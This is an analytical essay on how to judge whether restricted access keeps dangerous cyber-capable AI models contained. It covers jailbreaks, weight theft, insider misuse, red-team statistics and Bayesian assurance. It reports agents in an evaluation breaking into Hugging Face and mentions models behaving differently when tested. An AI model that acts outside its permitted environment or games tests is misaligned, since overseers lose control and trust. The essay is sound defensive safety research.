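# What evidence can establish that a deployment restriction contains a dangerous AI model

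## What it means to say that restricted access holds

A deployment restriction is a limit on who may use an AI model, or on which of its abilities users can reach. AI companies impose one when they judge that a model could do serious damage if misused but is too useful to withhold entirely. A prominent case began on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. It instead gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic restricted access because, it wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every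 major operating system and web browser. The partners were to find and repair the flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model.

That plan works only if the dangerous ability stays with the people Anthropic chose. A bank or government that relies on the restriction therefore needs to know first what it means for the restriction to hold, and then what evidence there is that it does.

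### The arrangements now in force

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, in over 15 countries, to the roughly 50 already in the programme, which it called Project Glasswing. In its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them. Safeguards are the measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model: training it to refuse, screening requests, monitoring use and banning accounts.

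On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its vetted Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) look for anything related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. For the Glasswing partners, it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic temporarily suspended both versions in June because of a US export-control order.

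Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), remarked on the speed of the change, since Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier. The gap was actually only seven days between the statement that nobody had built the necessary safeguards and the statement that Anthropic's were robust enough. Both may be true, since the work may have finished in that week. But a reader can't tell from the announcements alone, and would need to see the evidence behind the second statement.

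In August Anthropic added another kind of restriction, under which customers receive only finished output from Mythos, such as a suggested patch, and never prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model.

The current version is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security workers get access at one of three approval tiers, and the tier determines which safeguards are removed.

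- Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and analysing malicious software.
- Red Team Access is for organisations only, with up to 75 users each. It adds authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into a working attack.
- Specialized Access, with up to 25 users, is for testing systems like power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

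On its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic describes the users as vetted organisations. But an individual independent researcher can also apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with a government photo identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In April, "restricted to vetted partners" meant about 50 large institutions, but it now means a much looser restriction.

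OpenAI has built a similar system of tiered access, which started with a pilot in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the problem behind all such schemes, which is that the same request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it. OpenAI therefore checks who is asking. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced attack research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the model for Red customers, completed 95.0% of an internal set of requests for advanced attack work, while the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5%.

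Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the newest restricted model, GPT‑6 Cyber, went first to a small group of approved Red customers, with the rest of the Red tier to follow within weeks. At the end of November, OpenAI still required a separate approval for it. OpenAI offers its general model, GPT‑6.2 Astra, more widely, but only organisations with Red approval can have its refusals reduced. Individuals can apply for Blue but, with some exceptions, not for Red. Shao also reported that Google lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind Program.

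*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice of restricting access to AI models back to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT‑2 in stages for fear of disinformation. RUSI complains that each company still sets its own terms of access ad hoc. Without shared terms, two companies can both call a model "restricted" and mean quite different things.

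### Five ways a restriction can fail

**An outsider gets in.** Someone without approval obtains a working login or finds an unguarded path to the model, then uses it as a partner would. People without authorisation reached Mythos Preview this way in April 2026. Each approved organisation adds staff, laptops and suppliers that an outsider can target, so a programme with 200 members is harder to guard than one with 50. Anthropic requires approved organisations in the lowest tier to replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful. The higher tiers add background checks and company-controlled devices. For much of this, Anthropic relies on the organisations' own attestation, though its software also enforces some of the rules on keys.

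**An approved user misuses the model, or passes access on.** An identity check establishes who somebody is. It cannot establish what they will want next month. Both companies forbid customers to hand access to third parties without approval, and both monitor use. Anthropic by default keeps 30 days of traffic on Mythos models for this purpose, but eligible customers who already had an exemption can keep it, which leaves the company less to inspect if something goes wrong. (A thief who steals an engineer's key belongs under the previous heading. Here the engineer is the problem.)

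**Users get the withheld ability from the public version.** A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks are narrow and need new work for each request. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour at once, and Anthropic defines it as anything that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would in effect give users Mythos 5. OpenAI trains its Cyber models separately, but this only partly avoids the problem, because much of the restricted skill is already in the public model. The 1.5% completion rate of GPT‑5.6 Sol reflects refusals more than lack of skill. On one of OpenAI's exploit-writing tests, under the standard step limit, Sol with its outer filters removed did better than the specialised model.

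**Somebody steals the weights.** The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model on private machines, where there is no classifier, log or account to ban, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Preventing this depends on the security of the developer's computers and any others that hold the file, not on the rules for customers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stronger restrictions, including stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), when it judged that GPT‑6 Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber ability in its own risk framework.

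**The model acts outside its permitted environment**, possibly without any human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluation group, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI now treats this as a separate problem from misuse. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that the company had designed its additional safety work on Astra to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Vetting customers does little to prevent such actions, because an honest customer can start the task that goes wrong.

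Evidence about one of these routes is weak evidence about the others. A year of failed jailbreaks, for example, is no reason to think that the weights are safe. A company can also be strong on the route it tests most, which tends to be one that outsiders can test too, and weak on a route that outsiders can't see.

### The containment claim

A company can truthfully say "access is restricted" about any model with a login page. Before evidence can count for or against that statement, the company has to turn it into a containment claim, which specifies what danger the restriction keeps from which attackers, for how long, and the maximum risk that remains.

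A claim that restricted access holds should define the danger as an outcome, such as unauthorised people obtaining working cyberattacks. If a student gets hold of a partner's login and asks Mythos for help with an essay, that breach is good evidence that the restriction could be bypassed, but no one has obtained a cyberattack. The outcome can also occur without unauthorised access, since an authorised user can produce a working attack and pass it to someone without access.

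To specify which attackers a restriction must withstand, a company needs a threat model, which describes who might attack and their aims, skills, resources and starting access. A restriction that stops a bored teenager may not stop an intelligence service. Anthropic expects motivated adversaries, such as criminals who stand to profit from cyberattacks. This partly describes the attackers, but doesn't specify how much money and patience they have.

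A claim that restricted access holds should specify a period, because the safeguards, attackers' tools and the need for the restriction can all change. Anthropic keeps adjusting its safeguards after launch. The updates it lists for *Claude Fable 5.2* include a change to the biology safeguards on Fable 5 that substantially reduced false alarms. A test run before such a change is evidence only about the earlier system. Attackers' tools also improve. With GPT‑6 Cyber, OpenAI's researchers built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, more than five times as many as in a study with GPT‑5.6 Sol four months earlier. The need for the restriction may also end. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. On that view, a restriction provides time for repairs,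 and showing that it will hold for ten years would serve no purpose.

Companies leave the last blank, the remaining risk, empty more often than any other. It needs a number and a clear statement of what is being counted. An invented example, used throughout the rest of the argument, shows why.

A laboratory has a model called Heron. It offers Heron to the public with the dangerous cyber abilities blocked, and to 60 vetted organisations with those abilities unblocked. Its containment claim reads:

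> There is at most a 5% chance that, in the six months after release, any criminal group obtains a working exploit from Heron for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The groups considered have up to ten skilled members and $1 million to spend. They start with an ordinary public account or the help of one employee at an approved organisation.

The 5% here is for all such groups together over the whole six months. Call one group's whole connected effort a campaign, however many separate attempts it contains, and suppose that the laboratory expects 20 campaigns. If each has the same chance *p* of success, and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. To keep that below 5%, *p* must be below about 0.26%, or roughly 1 in 390. Had the laboratory meant 5% *per campaign*, the chance of at least one success would be about 64%. The same "5%" describes a rather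 good restriction in one reading and a bad one in the other. (Real campaigns are seldom independent, because attackers copy each other, and the figure of 20 is itself a guess that somebody would have to defend.)

The Heron claim covers break-ins, dishonest users, jailbreaks and stolen weights, but only when a criminal group of the stated size is behind them. It leaves out state intelligence services, dishonest employees of the laboratory, and anything Heron does of its own accord. These omissions are legitimate as long as readers can see them. However, a company could abuse this kind of claim by specifying weak attackers and a short period, which almost any restriction would withstand. If a foreign state is the most likely thief of the weights, a claim about criminals is less important, even if it is true and well supported. Somebody other than the laboratory should probably have a say in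 setting the claim's terms.

### Why "nobody can get in" is beyond any evidence

Since approved users already have access, "nobody can get in" is best read as the claim that no unapproved person will ever get the dangerous ability by any route. A single successful attack would refute this claim, but testing can't establish it even if every attack fails, because testers can't try every prompt, probe every piece of software, or test the restriction against next year's attackers.

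A software flaw can survive years of searching. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting a problem. It would have been wrong to infer from those runs that the line was sound.

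When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was "likely impossible". Its stated aim was to make any that remain so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This is much more believable than the absolute claim, and it has the right form, because Anthropic concedes some failures and says which ones matter. But "at scale" only hints at the danger, and Anthropic leaves the other three blanks empty: the size of attacker, the period and the level of risk. It is therefore hard to say which test result would count against the claim.

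The Heron claim can be tested and could turn out to be false. The laboratory can hire ten skilled attackers, give them $1 million and a public account, and see what they manage. It can also arrange a test bribe of a partner's employee. These trials would provide some evidence, but it is hard to know whether the laboratory could ever run enough of them to support a figure like 1 in 390. The claim expires after six months, and the laboratory then has to make a new one.

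### Where the evidence comes from

Companies already pay for several kinds of attack on their own systems, including penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in within an agreed scope and time. Anthropic describes penetration testing as simulating a cyberattack to see how someone might exploit a system's flaws. For a restricted model, testers target the logins, the servers and the partners' connections, so the results mainly show how well these resist break-ins and theft of the weights.

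Red teams are people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. For AI models, the term mostly refers to those who attack the safeguards by trying to jailbreak the public version. They may work for the company, a contractor or a government institute, and how much they find depends heavily on the time and access the company gives them.

With a bug bounty, a company makes a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. This can attract people the company would never have thought to hire. But the company has little control over what they try, and if nobody reports anything, it may not know how hard anybody looked.

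A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The Heron laboratory would need one because no single test covers both a bribed employee and a clever prompt, and because its 5% figure has to cover all the criminals' routes combined. Its safety case would also have to account for results that weaken the argument, such as a red team that ran out of time while still making progress.

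## How much a failed attack proves

Suppose the Heron laboratory hires ten separate teams to try to get a working exploit out of the model. Each team has ten skilled members and $1 million, and all ten teams fail. This is a clean result, meaning a test or a period of observation in which nobody saw an attack succeed. The laboratory wants to know how far the result supports its claim that the risk is at most 5%.

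It doesn't support it very far. Ten failures cannot even rule out a restriction that one campaign in four would break.

### What an observation can refute

Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show a computer system to be insecure but can never show it to be secure. His reason was that a system is secure only if certain events never happen, and nobody can observe that something will never happen. Herley reports that he had used a six-character, lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but somebody may still guess it.

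This is an old problem about generalising from experience. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* connects it with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must make predictions that could turn out false. Almost any observation agrees with a vague theory, so agreement is weak evidence for it. Having to write down what would refute a claim usually leads people to make the claim more precise.

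Herley was mainly attacking claims that a measure is necessary, such as "if you don't change your password regularly, you are not secure". This is a narrower target than his general argument suggests. To refute that claim, a critic would have to find someone who never changes a password and is secure, but nobody can observe that a person is secure. Security advice therefore accumulates, because a new attack can add a measure to the list but no observation can remove one. By contrast, one successful attack refutes a claim that a set of measures is sufficient. Herley also exempted predictions with a time limit.

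A containment claim is a claim that the restrictions are sufficient for a limited time, so people can test it if the company states its other conditions precisely. Herley gives "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition too loose to test. If a company had referred only to motivated adversaries, as Anthropic does, it could always reply after a break-in that this attacker was more motivated than the ones it had in mind.

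Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, assumes that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. He thinks counterexamples can still improve claims about security. When an attack succeeds, the defender repairs the system, works out why the existing defence missed the attack, changes the defence to catch the most general form of it, and then looks for the next attack. One of his examples is an image editor that Google added to its Android phones in 2018. In 2023 researchers found that when users cropped a picture, the part they had removed stayed in the file. A test in 2018 would probably have found no flaw, because nobody had thought to require that cropping delete anything.

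Böhme's procedure makes good use of successful attacks but little use of failed ones. I think failed attacks deserve more weight, because if a bounded claim can be refuted, a serious attempt that fails to refute it should count as some evidence for the claim.

How much a failed attack proves depends on how likely the attack would have been to succeed if the restriction did not contain the model. Failures by ten expert teams are better evidence than failures by ten unmotivated amateurs, because the experts would have been more likely to find a flaw if there was one.

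The Heron claim is more complicated because it is about a probability. One criminal group's success would make the claim much harder to believe but would not disprove it, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Ten failures are compatible with both a small risk and a fairly large one, so the laboratory has to work out how likely ten failures would be if the restriction were worse than claimed.

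### From clean campaigns to an upper bound

Assume that every campaign has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that the campaigns are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 50%, ten teams would all fail about once in a thousand times, and the laboratory could dismiss that possibility. If *p* were 10%, they would all fail 35% of the time, so it can't dismiss that one. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper bound:

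*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten campaigns, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is about 26%.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n*. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. The rule comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in 1983 for trials in which no patient suffers harm. At ten campaigns it gives 30% instead of 26%, but at a hundred the difference hardly matters.

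| Clean campaigns | 95% upper bound on *p* | Chance of at least one success in the next 20, if *p* is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,169 | 0.26% | 5% |

The "95%" means that if *p* were above the bound, a result this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that *p* has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

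The laboratory needs 299 clean campaigns to lower the bound to 1%. Even a 1% chance of success per campaign is not especially safe when many people attack, because fifty campaigns would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one success. Heron's claim, with its 20 expected campaigns, requires *p* to be below about 0.26%, and showing this takes 1,169 clean campaigns. At $1 million each, they would cost nearly $1.2 billion.

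The laboratory could try to save money by making its tests harder than real attacks, for instance by giving the teams Heron's source code. If a test campaign were ten times as likely to succeed as a real one, the laboratory would need only about a tenth as many campaigns, but it would have to justify the factor of ten. Engineers can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will stand under lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software usually has no comparable scale of stress. It fails under specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and a test that is harder in one respect may miss them all.

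### Comparing a weak restriction with a sound one

The upper bound leaves out what the same attackers would have done to a good restriction. A likelihood ratio brings this in. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds if the restriction is weak, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds if the restriction is sound. One campaign fails with probability 1 − *q*₁ in the weak case and 1 − *q*₀ in the sound case. Independent campaigns multiply, so the likelihood ratio of *n* failures is

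[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

The new odds that the restriction is weak are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 means the failed attack is strong evidence that the restriction is sound.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to AI testing. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. One failed campaign is then one ninth as likely against a weak system as against a sound one (0.1/0.9), so someone who began with even odds should now think the system nine times as likely to be sound as weak. If a stronger attack breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of sound ones, five failures give a ratio of about 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first attack. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how differently the attack performs against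 weak and sound systems, and a high success rate alone is a poor guide to it.

The laboratory cannot learn *q*₁ from a restriction that nobody has broken. Kaur proposes a positive control, a target known to be flawed, to measure how often the testers find the flaw. The laboratory could plant a flaw in a copy of Heron's safeguards and give it to teams without telling them. Suppose three of ten teams find the flaw, which puts *q*₁ at about 30%. Suppose also that 5% of campaigns would break even a sound restriction. Ten failed campaigns against the real Heron then have a likelihood ratio of (0.70/0.95)^10, or about 0.05, which turns even odds into roughly 21 to 1 in favour of soundness.

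That looks much better than "at most 26%", but three out of ten is a small sample, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. At the bottom of that interval, the same ten clean campaigns have a ratio of about 0.8 and are hardly evidence at all. Also, "sound" here meant a 5% chance of success per campaign, and at that rate Heron's 20 expected campaigns would probably include a successful attack, so the test has only separated a bad restriction from a mediocre one. The laboratory would need a little over 300 clean campaigns to separate the 0.26% that Heron needs from 1% with a tenfold shift in the odds.

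Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls, but that almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. The flaw planted in a control must also be about as hard to find as a real one. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the success rate on the control will overstate what testers can learn about the real target.

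How small the ratio must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur's threshold is 1/(*L* × *O*), where *O* is the starting odds that the system is unsafe and *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers a bad release a hundred times worse than a delay should require a ratio of 0.01 or less. In the Heron example with 30% and 5%, that would take 16 clean campaigns.

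### When a bigger benchmark stops helping

Many safety tests are benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts that researchers give a model. AdvBench, a well-known one, has 520 harmful requests. Kaur computed the probability that a model with a given true rate of harmful answers would complete such a test without giving any, and calls this the probability of false certification. The formula is again (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *n* is now the number of prompts instead of campaigns.

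| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The benchmarks are therefore adequate for common harms, and Kaur disagrees with critics who consider them nearly worthless. If harm occurs on 1 in 100 prompts, testing 299 prompts is enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the test needs 2,995 prompts, which is more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined.

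If a harm is rare enough, a laboratory can't run a benchmark long enough to be useful. Suppose that a laboratory can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, and wants a clean result to halve the odds that the harm rate is *p* rather than half of *p*. The smallest *p* for which this works is about ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5), or 1 in 72,000. For rates below that, Kaur recommends looking for a different kind of evidence instead of asking for longer benchmarks. The exact threshold depends on how many prompts the laboratory can run and how large a shift in the odds it requires.

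Kaur compares a harm rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%. Over 520 prompts, these would produce about five and about three harmful answers respectively, so a run with one harmful answer favours the lower rate, as a clean run does. The clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence, but because both runs favour the same rate, this doesn't show that a clean test could outweigh a successful attack. The comparison would not matter for a universal jailbreak, since one reproducible success is enough for everyone who hears about it.

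A low harm rate per prompt can also add up to a high risk over many prompts. After 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were that high, and each prompt were an independent try, an attacker who sent a thousand prompts would have a 99.7% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### What to count as one trial

All these formulas depend on the number of independent trials, which is easy to overcount. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer. Kaur thinks a company is most likely to misuse the method in its own favour by counting each prompt separately. A second trial requires a different person to start from the beginning without the first person's notes. The laboratory also cannot substitute hours of effort for the number of trials, because a thousand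 hours on one idea may still be one trial.

Kaur found the same ambiguity in the model card, a kind of public data sheet, for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and reported four (about 1.2%) for which it gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those responses were harmful. The share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that concerns users, is therefore missing. In nine public documents of this type, Kaur found only one result that included both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

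Even separate trials may have correlated results. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them tends to refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each cluster of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4.

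Campaigns run by the same person can also be correlated. Suppose 12 contractors run 25 campaigns each against Heron, and all 300 fail. If the campaigns are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If each contractor's campaigns always succeed or fail together, there are only 12 independent trials, and the bound is 22%. With a correlation of 0.1, the simple correction gives about 88 effective trials and a bound of 3.3%, but this is only a rough guide. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each contractor has their own chance of success, varying around a common average. At the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 2%.

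### Attackers who choose, copy and learn

The formulas treat attacks as random draws. Suppose there are a hundred ways of attacking Heron and one of them works. A team that picks one at random has a 1% chance of success, and ten such teams will all fail about 90% of the time. A criminal who reasons better, or who has read a leaked report, starts with the one that works. That criminal's chance of success is close to 100%, which is consistent with all ten campaigns having failed.

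Statisticians can partly correct for tests that don't match real use. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, by Bishop and Povyakalo, shows how to estimate the bound on a system's failure probability when it will face a different mix of demands from the one in the test. Engineers may have some idea of that mix for a nuclear plant's protection system, but the mix of attacks is much harder to know in advance, partly because attackers concentrate on the weaknesses they find. Kaur notes that researchers also lack a large public collection of real attack traffic to compare with their benchmarks. Without some assumption that links the tests to real attacks, a test in which every attack fails puts no upper limit on the real success rate.

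Böhme adds that people attack when they have a reason to. A system that people have little desire to break can seem secure for years. He cites a 2024 hacking contest at which Manfred Paul broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Billions of people had been using these browsers every day, and Google had its own well-known red team. A laboratory that pays its testers by the day may likewise learn less from them than it would from a criminal market.

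The numbers still have some value. Herley, himself a critic of unsupported claims, observes that attackers can seldom adapt without effort or expense. They have limited money, knowledge and patience, and models of attackers that assume realistic limits can be very useful in practice. In the urn example, the criminal still has to find out which of the hundred ways works.

Attackers also learn from each other. If 20 groups all try the same few ideas, they have fewer than 20 independent chances, so the probability that *anyone* succeeds is lower than the formula gives. But once one group has succeeded and sold its method, the others succeed too, which can make a breach much more damaging. Attackers' tools also improve, so *p* may be much higher in the last month a claim covers than in the first.

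Meanwhile, the laboratory keeps changing Heron. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that all security claims have a lifetime, and changes like these are one reason. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make things. They think the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

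*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes earlier work by Littlewood and Wright on counting test results after a repair. They found it more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the old results and start counting again. In one example, software that needed 4,602 successful runs in a row to pass would need 9,229 runs in all if one of them failed. For the Heron laboratory, a single success by a test team would raise the number of campaigns needed from 1,169 to about 1,850.

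### What aviation learned about very small risks

Engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. Makers of passenger aircraft have to keep the rate of catastrophic failure in some systems below one in a billion per hour of flight. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure such a low rate. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single test copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

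Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a period without failures. If a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A year without failure therefore gives only even odds of another. Heron's restriction would have to go nine and a half years without failing to have a 95% chance of lasting another six months, and by then Heron will no longer matter.

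Repairing faults as they are found brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures are removed first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and total testing time was 22 times that average. After 130, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but total testing time was 70 times the new average.

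A success rate of 1 in 390 is far higher than one in a billion, but it is still hard to establish because each trial takes so much effort. Butler and Finelli concede that even extreme levels of reliability may be testable for a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. Automated attackers could make something similar possible for AI by running thousands of campaigns at little cost. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. Cheaper computers had moved the limit. But they write that as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the judge that scores the tests can be trusted.

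*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists the assumptions behind such a bound, including a perfect judge and test cases drawn as they would occur in real use. An automated red team could easily fail to meet both. If the program that scores its attacks misses one working exploit in five, even a million campaigns with no recorded success would not reveal the error. The campaigns may also all share the tendencies of the one model that ran them.

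### Starting from a cautious opinion

The even odds on another clean year assume an observer who knows nothing about the system. The Heron laboratory does know something about its system, and it can use that knowledge through Bayesian inference. Before the tests, it writes down how probable it considers each value of *p*. These probabilities are called a prior, and the laboratory then updates them using the test results.

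A simple prior treats every *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean campaigns, the chance that the next 20 all fail is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 21). With ten clean campaigns, that is 11/31, or 35%. The laboratory needs 379 clean campaigns to reach 95%. The earlier figure of 1,169 was much higher because it gave a bound on *p*, whereas 379 gives a 95% chance that the next 20 all fail, averaged over all possible values of *p*. The Heron claim as written could mean either, so the laboratory also needs to specify which it means.

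One objection is that nobody holds that prior, and a different prior would give a different answer. Conservative Bayesian inference partly answers this. The assessors state only the few things they can defend, such as "there is at least a 50% chance that this software has no dangerous faults". They then search every prior that agrees with those statements and report the one that gives the worst result.

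In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) calculate worst-case predictions for a fleet of cars. If assessors initially gave the cars' safety system a 50% chance of being free of faults, and the fleet then drove for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is at least 83%. If they initially gave it a 90% chance, the figure is at least 97%.

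For Heron, "free of faults" means that no criminal group of the stated size could ever succeed. If the starting probability of this is 50%, ten clean campaigns guarantee at least a 75% chance that the next 20 groups fail. The worst case is a flaw that each campaign has about a 7% chance of finding. The ten teams would probably have found a flaw that was much easier to find, and the next 20 groups would probably miss one that was much harder. If the starting probability is 90%, the guarantee rises to 96%, just enough for the laboratory's claim.

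Most of this confidence comes from the assumed 90% chance that the system cannot be broken, which would guarantee a 90% chance of no successful attack before anyone ran a test. That assumption is hard to justify for a language model, since Anthropic itself does not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. Strigini and Povyakalo are writing about inherently simple products. A system that has to respond sensibly to any input probably doesn't qualify, but a small program that guards the weights file might, especially if it has a formal proof, though such a proof relies on assumptions of its own.

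Cautious assumptions can also require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad compared how many clean runs assessors need to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be clean. With the simple prior they needed 4,602, and with one set of conservative assumptions they needed 46,861, about ten times as many. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question and a particular set of results. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a seemingly pessimistic assessor who believes that any flawed system would fail almost at once. A single clean test will convince this assessor that the system is perfect.

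Assessors who suspect that their tests may be correlated can account for that doubt by using bounds that Salako and Zhao (2022) derive in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they report that if assessors start without enough confidence in the system, a long run of clean tests will eventually *lower* their confidence. In some scenarios, a few failures would have been more reassuring than none. This is because reliable software would produce an unbroken run of successes, but so would tests that merely repeat each other and miss a cluster of failures elsewhere.

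A laboratory that relies on the belief that its restriction is perfect also has to plan for a test team defeating it. If the assessors have not assessed how bad a flawed restriction might be, one successful attack reduces the worst-case figure to zero, and no number of later campaigns in which every attack fails will raise it. To avoid this, they need separate evidence that any flaws would be hard to exploit.

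## Penetration tests of the systems around the model

To learn how hard it is to exploit flaws in the computer systems around a model, a company has to let someone try, usually through a penetration test. The testers don't test the model's refusals, because an attacker who obtains a working login or a copy of the weights may not need a jailbreak.

### How a test runs

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2008, sets out a common procedure for penetration tests that consists of planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

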